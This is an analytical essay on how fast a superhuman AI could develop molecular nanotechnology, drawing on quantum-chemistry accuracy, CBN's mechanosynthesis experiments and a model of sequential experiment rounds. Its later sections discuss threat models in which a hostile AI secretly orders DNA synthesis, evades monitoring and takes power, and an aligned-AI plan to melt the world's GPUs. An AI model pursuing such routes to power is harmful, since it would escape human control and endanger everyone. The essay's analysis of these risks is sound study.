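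Lack of money explains more on the probe-microscope route. CBN, with steady funding, got much further than Moriarty's group had in its ten months on diamond. But CBN also changed the microscope and the material, so its success is evidence both that funding helped and that the original plan was hard.

The two causes also reinforce each other, since funders avoid work that looks very hard and would produce nothing to sell until it is finished. Drexler and Phoenix's estimate of a decade with proper funding is still untested because nobody provided the funding.

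### Where the experts agree

Supporters and most informed critics accept that some kind of molecular machinery can build things with atomic precision. They disagree about how many materials such machinery could work with, and about whether soft machines could ever build hard ones. Of Open Philanthropy's five interviewees, Drexler, Jones and Marblestone favoured starting with soft materials, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about probe microscopes. Jones and Shalizi expect the successful machines to keep resembling biology, but Drexler sees soft machines as a step towards dry factories.

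Reviewers and researchers also widely agree that calculations cannot settle whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible. RAND's analysts asked for more research in 1995, the National Research Council asked for demonstrations in 2006, and Allis said in 2026 that only laboratory work could end the argument. None of them has produced a timetable that others in the field accept.

Open Philanthropy's interviewees also agreed that a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret. They disagreed about how plausible such a secret project was. They were presumably thinking of research at human speed. An AI that could do years of design work in days might give outsiders much less warning.

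## How much an AI could work out by calculation

An AI could do much of the design work for molecular machines on a computer, but it could not yet predict which of two outcomes with similar energies a new mechanosynthesis reaction will produce. Physicists have known the equations that govern such reactions since the 1920s, but solving them exactly takes far too much computation, so chemists use approximations. How much laboratory work a superhuman AI could skip depends on how good those approximations can become and how much a designer can avoid relying on them.

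### Why atoms are expensive to simulate

The electrons in a molecule repel one another, so a program cannot treat them one at a time. An exact description needs a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. Suppose a program divides each direction in space into ten steps. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million combinations, and ten have 10^30. More efficient programs store fewer numbers, but Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that the computation needed for an exact solution still grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Doubling the size of the molecule therefore roughly squares the amount of computation.

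The practical method that chemists trust most is a form of coupled cluster theory called CCSD(T). It starts from a simplified picture in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. It then corrects for how electrons avoid each other in pairs and, more roughly, in threes. The computing time it needs grows as about the seventh power of the size of the system.

Most calculations in this field use density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are, and the computing time grows as about the cube of the number of electrons.

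Doubling the number of atoms therefore multiplies the cost by 2^7, or 128, for coupled cluster and by 2^3, or 8, for DFT. If a calculation on 16 atoms took an hour by either method, larger ones would take this long:

| Atoms | Coupled cluster | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 32 | 5 days | 8 hours |
| 64 | 1.9 years | 2.7 days |
| 128 | 239 years | 3 weeks |

DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one of its terms, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler effects electrons have on one another. Chemists choose among hundreds of approximations to it. They aim for "chemical accuracy", an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), or 0.043 eV per molecule. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fivefold.

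### The case against designing without experiments

The physicist titotal argued in 2023 that researchers would still need experiments even with better theory. Exact solutions are infeasible, the approximations used instead also require more computing power as systems grow, and a high-quality simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Titotal expected machine learning to speed up some calculations and make some larger ones possible, so researchers could examine more materials, but they would still need a laboratory.

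The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company agreed, and had found it very hard to get laboratory results to match simulations because the errors were often larger than the energy differences that decided the reaction. The founder also said that many of the reaction sequences Freitas and Merkle had calculated turned out to be wrong when they got the money to try them, but gave no details.

The founder was more hopeful about simulating machine parts. If a gear is rigid and turns slowly, no bonds form or break, so a designer can treat its atoms as balls joined by springs. The computation this takes grows only as the square of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms quadruples it. The founder thought AI could greatly speed up this part of the work, but that the first machines would still take years of laboratory work, no matter who designed them.

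This is useful testimony from someone who has tried, but some of the technical claims behind it are wrong. The founder said that nobody writes programs for the seventh-power methods, because the largest thing they could simulate is helium. In *Reactive Chemistry at Unrestricted Coupled Cluster Level*, Allen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a method on 3,119 arrangements of atoms, in molecules of up to 16 atoms. Smalley counted between five and 15 atoms around a typical reaction site, so the most trusted method can already handle a cluster of about that size. A designer can treat the surrounding atoms with a method that needs less computation. Cowie and colleagues simulated CBN's reactions in this layered way, although they used DFT for the inner layer.

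The founder also said it was provable that no method faster than the third- and fourth-power ones could be accurate in every case. When another participant asked for the proof, the founder replied that DFT ignores the weak attractions between molecules that Drexler's machines depend on. Some versions of DFT do have this fault, but programs routinely correct it with an added term, and it proves nothing about methods that nobody has invented yet.

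The same participant made a better argument by pointing out that protein folding is also extremely hard in the worst case, yet AI predicts it well. The founder answered that the AI had learned from hundreds of thousands of measured protein structures. No such collection exists for mechanosynthesis, so a program trained on approximate calculations would inherit their errors and could not detect them. This is a serious obstacle, but it does not rule out the approach, because a program can also learn from the few calculations that are very accurate.

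### What learned models could predict by 2026

Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing term in DFT. They trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them calculated at coupled-cluster accuracy. A program that uses Skala still solves the DFT equations, and needs about as much computation as the less demanding versions of DFT.

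On a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kcal/mol. The best of four widely used functionals, of a type that takes three to six times as long to evaluate, scored 3.2. This result contradicts the founder's claim that 80 years of research had brought nobody closer to a simple shortcut. But on one set of energy barriers for various types of reaction, three of the four slower functionals did slightly better than Skala, whose average error was 1.75 kcal/mol.

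Skala reached chemical accuracy on one important test, predicting the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart into single atoms. Its average error was 0.92 kcal/mol on the 183 molecules whose electrons have one dominant arrangement. Including another 17 molecules, in which several arrangements matter at once, raised the average to 1.23 kcal/mol, which implies an average error of about 4.6 kcal/mol (0.2 eV) on those 17. Skala's training data contained no molecules like them.

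This weakness matters because CBN's transfers all end with a stretched bond breaking, and stretching a bond until it breaks can put an ordinary molecule into the same condition. Skala also had an average error of 12.7 kcal/mol (0.55 eV) on a set of problems chosen to expose a known fault of DFT, in which an electron wrongly repels itself. Luise and colleagues say that accurate training data for molecules with several competing arrangements will require scientific and computational advances.

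A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them from the atoms' positions, without modelling the electrons. It is trained on a large number of quantum calculations. Allen and colleagues built one that takes about 15 milliseconds for a molecule of fewer than 20 atoms.

Several of the leading potentials learned from a collection called OMol25. According to *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025), it contains more than 101 million DFT calculations covering 83 elements, and took at least 6 billion processor-hours to produce, or about 60 hours per calculation. *DPA4* (2026) gives the errors of two of these potentials, both from Meta's UMA family, on molecules with unfamiliar compositions. They appear here beside the results for Skala and for Allen and colleagues' potential:

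| Model | Task | Typical error | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skala | Pulling apart 183 ordinary small molecules | 0.92 kcal/mol (0.04 eV) | Very accurate calculations |
| UMA, medium | Energies of unfamiliar compositions | 1.14 kcal/mol (0.05 eV) | DFT |
| UMA, small | Energies of unfamiliar compositions | 1.45 kcal/mol (0.06 eV) | DFT |
| Allen and colleagues' potential | Energy barriers of reactions | 5.8 kcal/mol (0.25 eV) | Coupled cluster |
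| Allen and colleagues' potential | Pulling hydrogen off 11 larger molecules | 11.2 kcal/mol (0.49 eV) | Coupled cluster |

The UMA figures overstate the models' accuracy for this purpose, because they measure how closely the models match DFT and leave out any error in DFT itself.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. Prediction is close to a solved problem when a molecule only twists around one of its bonds. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) compared several models on the energy barriers to this twisting, and all had average errors well below 1 kcal/mol. Bond breaking is much harder to predict. In one of Allen and colleagues' tests, a hydrogen atom moved from one end of a three-atom molecule to the other. Their potential predicted the product's energy to within 0.024 eV but overestimated the barrier by 0.467 eV.

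Errors in calculated forces are also a problem, because in mechanosynthesis the pulling force determines which bond breaks. Allen and colleagues compared three common versions of DFT with coupled cluster on structures taken from along reaction paths. The forces typically differed by 0.7 to 1.3 nanonewtons, while a covalent bond usually breaks under a pull of several nanonewtons. Some of this error came from a common shortcut that keeps electrons in pairs even when a bond is breaking, so a careful chemist could reduce it. But the forces from coupled cluster were also unreliable close to where a bond's electrons stop pairing, and the team had to discard those structures.

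Still, Allen and colleagues used a small amount of good data to make a general potential much more accurate for reacting molecules. The potential had been trained mainly on crystals, and further training on their coupled-cluster results cut its typical force error from 0.77 to 0.18 eV per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre), without any laboratory measurements. An AI could extend this method to the clusters of carbon, silicon and germanium that mechanosynthesis needs. The method is less certain to work for whole surfaces, because Allen and colleagues worked only with separate molecules of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, and describe extending it to solids and liquids as an open challenge.

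### Choosing reactions with room for error

Drexler deals with inaccurate predictions by choosing designs that do not need accurate ones, much as an engineer who is unsure how strong a beam is can make it thicker. He calls this approach exploratory engineering, and *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his description of it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". His model is Tsiolkovsky's early work on rockets, and he had reasoned in much the same way about protein design in 1981.

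For a chemical reaction, the room for error is the gap between the barrier to the wanted reaction and the barrier to its closest competing reaction. At room temperature, limiting errors to one per diamond block in *Nanosystems* requires a gap of about 0.67 eV. If calculated gaps are typically wrong by 0.25 eV, a cautious designer might add three times that to the required gap and accept only reactions with a calculated gap of at least 1.4 eV. If the typical error were 0.04 eV, a calculated gap of 0.8 eV would be enough by the same rule.

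Better approximations would therefore lengthen the list of reactions a designer can trust. Smalley expected that list to be very short, but even a crude method might leave a few reactions on it. This is a good answer to the claim that approximation errors rule out design. Finding the complete set of reactions that a factory needs is harder. If a necessary step has no version with a wide gap, the designer must test it in the laboratory or redesign the product to avoid it.

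A wide gap also protects only against rival reactions that the designer has considered. Chemists look for these reactions by searching for transition states, the highest-energy points on the easiest paths from one arrangement of atoms to another. *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested such searches on 29 known reactions. The best learned model succeeded on 97 percent and the worst on 83 percent.

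If a reaction had ten possible rivals and a search found each one at the best model's success rate, the search would still miss at least one of them 29 percent of the time. An AI could lower this risk by repeating the search with different models and starting points, but it would have no list of known answers to check whether it had found every rival.

A designer can leave room for error most easily when working with a finished factory, because they can choose any tool the factory can make. Whoever builds the first machine has to start with the tools, surfaces and reactions that chemists already have, and some of these leave very little room for error.

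### Calculated and observed results at CBN

CBN's experiments make it possible to compare calculations with real mechanosynthesis:

| Case | Calculation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Germanium tool, patterned silicon | Bond to the tool stronger than bond to the surface by 0.06 eV | Carbon pair ended up on the surface in 184 of 197 attempts |
| Germanium tool, bare silicon | Bond to the tool stronger by 0.03 eV | Carbon stayed on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts |
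| Carbon tool, bare silicon | Bond to the tool stronger by 0.30 eV | Tool kept its carbon and removed silicon in all 163 attempts |
| Chain of four carbon atoms | More stable than the alternatives by over 2 eV | Images match the predicted shape, except for one missing dark line |

The first case supports the sceptics. The calculated gap of 0.06 eV (1.4 kcal/mol) is little more than chemical accuracy, and it favoured the wrong outcome. The company's other paper put the gap between the same two bonds at half that, and Blue and colleagues acknowledge that such a small difference makes the product hard to predict. Cowie and colleagues also calculated the bond energies for small stand-in molecules, not for the whole tool and surface.

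If the new bond formed and then broke, the tool and the surface would both look unchanged, and the operator would try a deeper approach. The counts may therefore leave out some cases in which the surface bond broke.

Small errors in calculated energies matter more at low temperatures. At 4 K, *kT* is about 0.0003 eV. If barrier heights determined which of two bonds broke, a difference of 0.01 eV would make the bond with the lower barrier break in nearly every attempt. None of the learned models in the table of errors comes close to being accurate to 0.01 eV.

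The same two bonds competed on patterned and bare silicon, but silicon atoms came off the bare crystal far more easily. A designer who compared only those two bond energies would have missed this difference, even with exact values.

Simulating the whole pull worked better. In Cowie and colleagues' simulation of the patterned site, the carbon pair ended up in the same place as in the laboratory. The simulation also gave only one likely side reaction at the moment of contact, in which the tool takes a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site, and this was one of the most common failures in the laboratory. But the paper presents these calculations together with the results, so it does not show that anyone made the prediction before the experiment. The calculations also did not account for 11 of the failures, which each gave a different result.

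The carbon tool is the best evidence for exploratory engineering. The team did start from a prediction in this case, and swapping the germanium atom for carbon made the gap about ten times wider. An error of a few hundredths of an electronvolt then no longer mattered, so they did not need to know the exact force at which each bond would break. The four-carbon chain is similar, because its lead of 2 electronvolts over the alternatives is so large that even the worst errors Allen and colleagues found would not reverse it.

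The team also shortened the tool's legs and did not report trying either change alone, so the new atom may not account for all of the improvement. The calculated bond energies indicated only the direction of the effect, not how reliable the tool would be. It took 163 attempts to show that the tool nearly always succeeds.

### What AI's mathematical proofs imply

In 2026 AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that an AI can find reasoning that experts have missed. So it is unwise to argue, as the nanotechnology founder did, that because chemists have searched for 80 years, an AI will find no better approximation.

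A theoretical breakthrough can change very little in practice. Suppose an AI proved that the computing time for DFT need only grow as the 2.9995th power of the system's size, instead of the third power. Doubling the number of atoms would multiply the computing time by 7.997 instead of 8, which would save a chemist almost no time. Skala was more useful because it made the answers more accurate in about the same computing time.

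A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line with no outside information, but checking a chemical approximation requires comparing it with a more accurate calculation or an experiment. An AI could do the more accurate calculation by itself for small clusters of atoms, and superhuman mathematical ability would probably help it extend accurate methods to larger ones.

An AI cannot work out the condition of a particular piece of equipment by calculation. CBN's tools can attach to the surface in several ways, and Cowie and colleagues simulated only one of them. An operator needs to know which way a tool has attached, whether a stray molecule lies near the building site, and how far the aim has drifted.

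The founder compared designing without experiments to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where ten thousand geniuses with a billion years to think would do no better than anyone else. The comparison is good for the state of a surface, which nobody can deduce from known equations, but poor for the energy of a bond, because those equations determine it and a better reasoner may find a way to solve them with less computation.

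Another participant took the thought experiment more seriously, and supposed that the ten thousand had perfect memories and enough computing power for 10^30 operations, but could run no useful experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of developing the technology, and the founder gave them none. Neither offered a calculation, and they disagreed mostly about how much anyone could still learn from existing data. The founder thought there was too little relevant data for superhuman analysis to help much. The other side thought an AI might notice patterns people had missed, or find a narrow class of materials in which simple rules hold.

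If a calculation is shown to be infeasible, an AI may look for a route that avoids it. Attackers have similarly broken ciphers that were provably secure on paper by timing the machines that ran them, which the proofs had not considered. In mechanosynthesis, the AI could choose reactions with wider gaps, prepare a separate design for each plausible value of an unknown quantity, or ask a laboratory for the single most informative measurement. The last two are probably the most practical, and both involve an experiment. CBN's chemists could not tell from bond energies what the germanium tool would do, but an AI could have ordered the germanium and carbon versions together and chosen between them after a single round of tests.

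## How much laboratory work would remain, and how long it would take

How soon an AI could develop molecular nanotechnology depends mainly on how many rounds of experiments must be done one after another. Faster thinking could shorten a project from almost 30 years to about three, even if each experiment took as long as before. Finishing in weeks would require either no more than a few dozen rounds or rounds much shorter than a day. Nobody knows how many rounds the technology needs, and this is the main disagreement between the two sides.

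### The case for a short testing phase

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence running on existing computers would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, it would do 27 years of thinking in a day.

They accept that an AI would still have to wait for results. Another supplement to their book, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to an hour and 12 minutes, because the shopper still spends an hour in the shop.

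But they think an AI could shorten the laboratory work too. It might realise that old data already contain the answer, or run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable one. It might order a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. It could also take its ten best guesses and design a device that works whichever of them is right. Their example of old data is general relativity, which already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein completed it. A careful thinker did not have to wait for astronomers to test the theory on new observations, which they first did in 1919, more than three years later.

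Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* goes much further. Aliens from a universe with different physics send humanity one picture every ten years, and human physicists work out most of the alien physics from the first few. The humans, who live far faster than the aliens, eventually get onto the alien internet, solve the alien version of protein folding, order molecules by mail and pay somebody to mix them. The mixture assembles itself into simple nanomachines, which build better ones. All this takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

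The story makes a good case that data can contain much more than people get out of them, but it is a weaker guide to how long nanotechnology would take. The humans in it live about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, whereas an AI running at 10,000 times human speed would get 82 years of thought in three days. Every mixture in the story also works the first time, which assumes the point in dispute.

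Yudkowsky notes that a single yes-or-no result cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Even so, 30 such results could in principle pick out one possibility from about a billion, so a month of daily experiments could be enough as far as information theory is concerned. The difficulty is finding 30 experiments that each split the remaining possibilities roughly in half, and having the equipment to run them.

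### The case for years in the laboratory

One critic of the scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory agrees that a superhuman AI would need less data than people do, but thinks the necessary data do not exist yet. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Nanomachines have no such standard parts. An AI would have to make the molecules, measure how they interact, build prototypes and find out why they failed.

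CBN's work on hydrogen removal gives some idea of what this involves. Barrera and colleagues had tried shaping their probe inside the microscope, by touching it to the sample or applying a high voltage, but neither method was reliable. Heating worked much better, though the result depended on the temperature and duration. On a set of test probes, 30 seconds at 1,100 °C left lumps tens of nanometres high, while two minutes at 1,200 °C left clean terraces. The team also bakes the probe holder beforehand, because leftover water causes defects at the tip. An AI might have guessed some of this from published work on silicon, but it would have needed a test to confirm the guess.

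Yudkowsky replied to the critic that the same kind of reasoning would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. At the time, he claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for proteins chosen to be predictable. AI much weaker than a superintelligence has since predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general.

This is a fair reason not to declare things impossible for an AI, but it is weaker evidence about how long they would take. The protein programs were trained on decades of measurements, so most of the laboratory work was already done. In mechanosynthesis, that work has barely begun. CBN's three papers on moving atoms with its tools report 739 attempts in total.

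Another participant in that discussion gave a better reason to expect fast progress. Engineers need detailed physics only for their basic parts. The designer of a transistor has to simulate how charge flows through it, but a circuit designer only needs to know how the transistor behaves. If molecular machines work the same way, most of the experiments would come early, and later machines would need far fewer.

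### A simple model

Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that almost nobody estimates how long AIs would need to develop a particular technology. It suggested choosing one, stating some assumptions about the AI, and working out the time from there. A very simple version for nanotechnology is:

*T* = *n*(*L* + *t*)

Here *T* is the total time, *n* is the number of rounds of experiment that must be done one after another, *L* is the laboratory time for each round, and *t* is the time people or an AI need to interpret the result and plan the next round.

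Suppose a project needs 1,000 rounds, each with one day in the laboratory and nine days of thought. People would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would cut the nine days to 78 seconds, and the project would take 2.7 years, almost exactly a tenth of the time. Its thinking would total less than 22 hours, so making it faster still would save less than a day. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. One sceptic who applied the law to AI research guessed that an AI would be perhaps ten times faster than people, not millions of times.

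To finish within a month, the AI would have to succeed within 30 rounds of experiments if each took a day, or within 1,000 if each took 43 minutes.

Running experiments in parallel helps because *n* is the number of rounds, not the number of experiments. A thousand laboratories can run a thousand independent tests in one round. But if 50 of the tests form a chain, each depending on the result before it, the project needs at least 50 rounds, however many laboratories it has. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of engineers could double in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds.

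An AI could shorten some sequences of experiments by running every possible follow-up at the same time instead of waiting for each result. Doing ten rounds at once would take 1,023 experiments instead of ten if each round had two possible results, and more than a billion if each had ten. This doesn't work when an experiment needs the product of an earlier one. For example, a third-generation machine can't be tested until a second-generation machine has built it.

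Choosing experiments well can save more. If one design in 1,000 works, an AI that tried them one at a time would need about 500 rounds on average. If it could find tests that each ruled out half of the remaining designs, it would need ten. Quick, unreliable tests can also help if several are run at once. If each test is right 80 percent of the time, the majority result of 11 tests is right almost 99 percent of the time. This works only if the tests fail independently, and a dirty surface or a faulty batch of tools could spoil all 11.

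Faster instruments reduce *L*, but somebody has to develop them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and used better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in its last two years. The project had already been running for about 11 years when that equipment arrived. An AI would probably have developed the equipment sooner, but the new machines would still have needed rounds of testing.

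### How long a round takes now

An attempt with CBN's microscope may take only about 35 minutes. In the hydrogen removal that Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, the operator took at least seven images: two before the reaction, one after each of four approaches, and one with a second molecule to check the result. This estimate assumes that each image took five minutes. At that rate, one microscope running day and night could repeat all 739 of CBN's counted attempts in 18 days, or carry out 1,000 in less than a month.

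Preparing a sample takes longer. The team heats the silicon to 650 °C for several hours to drive off gas, then to 1,200 °C for at least five minutes, and lets it cool for at least 20 minutes before adding the tool molecules. But a laboratory can prepare the next sample while the current one is in the microscope, and the team can clean the same probe a dozen times or more by heating it. A well-equipped laboratory could therefore keep the microscope in use most of the time.

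New tools are a bigger obstacle, because chemists have to synthesise, purify and check each new kind of molecule. Suppose that takes three weeks. If an AI needed 100 new tools and had to see how each one performed before designing the next, the chemistry alone would take nearly six years. If it could order them in four batches of 25, the chemistry would take 12 weeks. So designing several tools at once would save far more time here than another increase in thinking speed.

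Building a machine would also take longer than testing a reaction. Drexler's rough sketch of a molecular arm in *Nanosystems* called for millions of atoms, but *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* mentions a later design for a similar device that needs only 2,596. If a microscope could place all of those atoms two at a time, as CBN does with carbon, it would need 1,298 transfers. At 35 minutes each, they would take a month of continuous work if every transfer succeeded. Drexler's minimal assembler, with 20 million atoms, would take one microscope about 670 years at that rate, or 116 days at one transfer a second. An AI could shorten the work by using many microscopes or by steering them with fewer images, but thinking faster between transfers would not be enough alone.

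Rounds on the protein route can be quicker, because companies already sell the main steps. In 2008 Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories advertised a 72-hour turnaround for made-to-order DNA and protein. Engineers have since built a machine that receives a DNA sequence by email and makes the DNA, protein or even virus without human help. Its developers say it does in a day or two what used to take weeks or months. At two days a round, an AI could fit 15 rounds into a month.

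That would be enough for some tasks. The AI agents that designed thrombin binders needed only three rounds to get good results, even though a hidden fault ruined the first. A protein machine that builds a stiff solid could have such faults in many more places, and one fault can stay hidden until somebody fixes another.

### What AI has sped up so far

The largest speed-ups reported in 2025 and 2026 are in thinking, design and analysis. In August 2026, *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Anthropic's models had designed proteins to bind 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked. Designing such proteins used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. A high success rate reduces the number of rounds of design and testing as well as the thinking time, because the first batch is likely to contain a design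 that works.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems that plan biomedical research. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experiments, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, found a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Each took hours to do reading, planning and interpretation that would take a research team weeks or months. In the model's terms, this greatly reduces *t* but leaves *L* unchanged. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that human experts still chose which of Co-Scientist's ideas to test in the laboratory.

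A self-driving laboratory would connect such a system to robots that carry out the experiments, so no round would have to wait for a person to return. That could shorten *L* considerably where people cause most of the delay, but it would shorten it much less where most of the time goes to heating samples, growing cells or waiting for slow reactions.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 600 scientists about their use of AI, suggests that testing has become a bottleneck. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The paper concludes that delays are moving from computation to physical experiments and checking. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said that discovery is still held back by tasks that AI may not yet be good at.

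Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much more science AI could produce. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, scientists in fields such as chemistry and biology spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. The study's model predicts that if AI did everything else, these fields would produce three to four times as much for the same budget, compared with 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics. With current AI, the predicted gain in chemistry is 1.41 times.

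By Amdahl's law, removing the other 60 percent of the work would make a single project only 2.5 times faster. The study's figure is higher, presumably because the money saved on thinking could pay for more experiments. That would produce more results per year across chemistry, but it would not shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before.

AI can progress quickly where testing is quick, as it has in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It has found that this length has been doubling every few months. Most of its tasks involve software, where a model can often run a program, see it fail and try again within minutes. A nanotechnology project could test its design programs and microscope controls this quickly, but not its chemistry.

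Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a superhuman AI, which might choose much better experiments and redesign the laboratory around them. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues covers scientists who use today's AI as an assistant, in laboratories set up for human researchers. METR's results show how fast AI is improving at tasks that need little or no laboratory time. Neither source covers a superhuman AI or provides data on how many rounds of experiments building a molecular arm would take.

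### What weeks, years and decades would require

The model can at least show what each timetable assumes. In this table the AI's thinking time is too small to matter:

| Total time | Rounds that would give it | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 30 of one day, or 1,000 of 43 minutes | Existing tools and instruments are enough to start, and the first machines work almost as designed |
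| Just under 3 years | 1,000 of one day | New tools and equipment arrive before the project needs them |
| About 19 years | 1,000 of one week | Most rounds need a new molecule, sample or instrument |

An estimate of one month from today's starting point is very hard to defend. Nobody has a working fabricator, and even starting with one, Phoenix's plan takes almost 40 days to grow a tabletop factory if every design works the first time. To build a factory within weeks, an AI would need a very short path to the first fabricator and a faster way to multiply its machines. It might find both, perhaps by a route nobody has thought of, but existing experiments give no particular reason to expect that.

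An estimate of a few years is easier to defend, provided that the technology works at all. Suppose the work takes ten generations of machines, and each generation needs 20 one-day rounds of experiments plus a month to make new tools. The AI would finish in about 16 months, and Phoenix's growth stage would add little more than a month. These numbers are only illustrative, but none of them requires experiments to run faster than they do now. The schedule would require generous funding, laboratories that work every day and an AI that rarely chooses a dead end.

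The same route would take more than ten years if each generation required a year of work on new equipment instead of a month of work on new tools. It would take decades if each generation also needed hundreds of slow rounds, or if the step from protein machines to stiff ones failed and the AI had to start again from probe microscopes. Very fast thinking would not prevent these delays, but it would help the AI notice sooner that it was on the wrong path.

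CBN could probably narrow the range more than anyone else. Its published success rates cover only attempts with finished tools. To estimate *n*, a forecaster would also need to know how many tool designs the company tried and abandoned, how long each took to make, and how many of the failures a better calculation would have predicted.

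## Whether a plan for an aligned AI can count on nanotechnology

Writers on AI risk warn that a hostile superhuman AI would find some technology powerful enough to defeat humanity, and that this might be molecular nanotechnology. They also propose that an aligned AI develop nanotechnology for a pivotal act. If nanotechnology proved impossible, the warning could still be right, because the hostile AI might win in some other way, but the plan would fail. The plan would also fail if the machines arrived too late or people could not control them. It therefore needs much stronger evidence about nanotechnology than the warning does.

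### Any route, or one in particular

Suppose a hostile AI had ten routes to power, each with a 20 percent chance of working. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one route would work is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. A planner who had committed to one of those routes would have a 20 percent chance. The 89 percent is too high if the routes share an obstacle, such as monitoring that the AI must evade in all ten. Even then, the AI can switch to another route when one fails.

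In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea of artificial blood cells like the ones Freitas designed. His exact design may well fail, but they think some other design could work, since in engineering "it only takes one success." Part of this reasoning applies to planning around molecular nanotechnology, which also needs only one working route and could start from proteins or from probe microscopes.

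But a planner has much less time to keep looking. In a published 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky estimated that the period when only a few groups have an AI that could become dangerous would last three months to two years at best. Even an optimistic development schedule of about 17 months would leave at most seven months for testing and using the machines.

People directing an aligned AI could work openly, whereas the hostile AI in Yudkowsky's email scenario has to work in secret. They could, for example, buy a hundred microscopes and hire chemists to run them. This advantage grows with the amount of laboratory work nanotechnology requires.

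A planner could also give the aligned AI the same flexibility as the hostile AI by telling it to end the danger in whatever way works best. But people would then have to trust its judgement about everything from chemistry to politics. Asking for one piece of engineering might keep the job small enough to supervise, but the plan would then depend on that engineering.

### Five conditions

For the plan to work, all of these have to be true:

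1. Somebody has an AI that can design the machines and direct the research.
2. Its operators have good reason to trust it with the task.
3. They can give it laboratories, materials and money, and no government stops them.
4. It produces designs and machines that people can check.
5. People can make enough of the machines, and use them, before a rival builds a dangerous AI.

If each condition has a 70 percent chance and the conditions are independent, all five hold with probability 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. Other starting figures give very different totals:

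| Chance of each condition | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

These percentages are only illustrative, and anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. Still, for even odds of success, each condition needs about an 87 percent chance, and it is hard to see what would justify that much confidence in the fourth or fifth today.

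Several of the conditions would probably tend to hold or fail together, because an easier technology would need a less capable AI, fewer experiments and less time. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding if it is easy and a 45 percent chance if it is hard. Each condition still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to about 40 percent.

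Some conditions may also conflict. The more capable an AI is, the harder it may be for people to know whether they can trust it. If the first two conditions each had a 70 percent chance of holding but conflicted as much as possible, both would hold 40 percent of the time instead of 49 percent. The overall chance would then fall from 17 to about 14 percent.

Fallback technologies would raise the plan's chance of success. Under the original assumptions, nanotechnology has about a 34 percent chance of meeting the last three conditions. If two other technologies could do the same job and each had the same independent chance, at least one of the three would succeed about 72 percent of the time. But all three depend on a capable AI that people can trust, which has a 49 percent chance, so the plan's overall chance is about 35 percent. Adding more technologies would not raise it above 49 percent.

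The third condition is partly political. Someone asked Yudkowsky whether a government would back the team that melted the world's GPUs, since without that backing the nearest authority would arrest the team and take its AI. He answered that he could not see how anyone would get into that position in anything like the current world. He found it easier to imagine an AI company making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would align the AI. The questioner replied that larger governments would be very tempted to seize the AI from such a small state.

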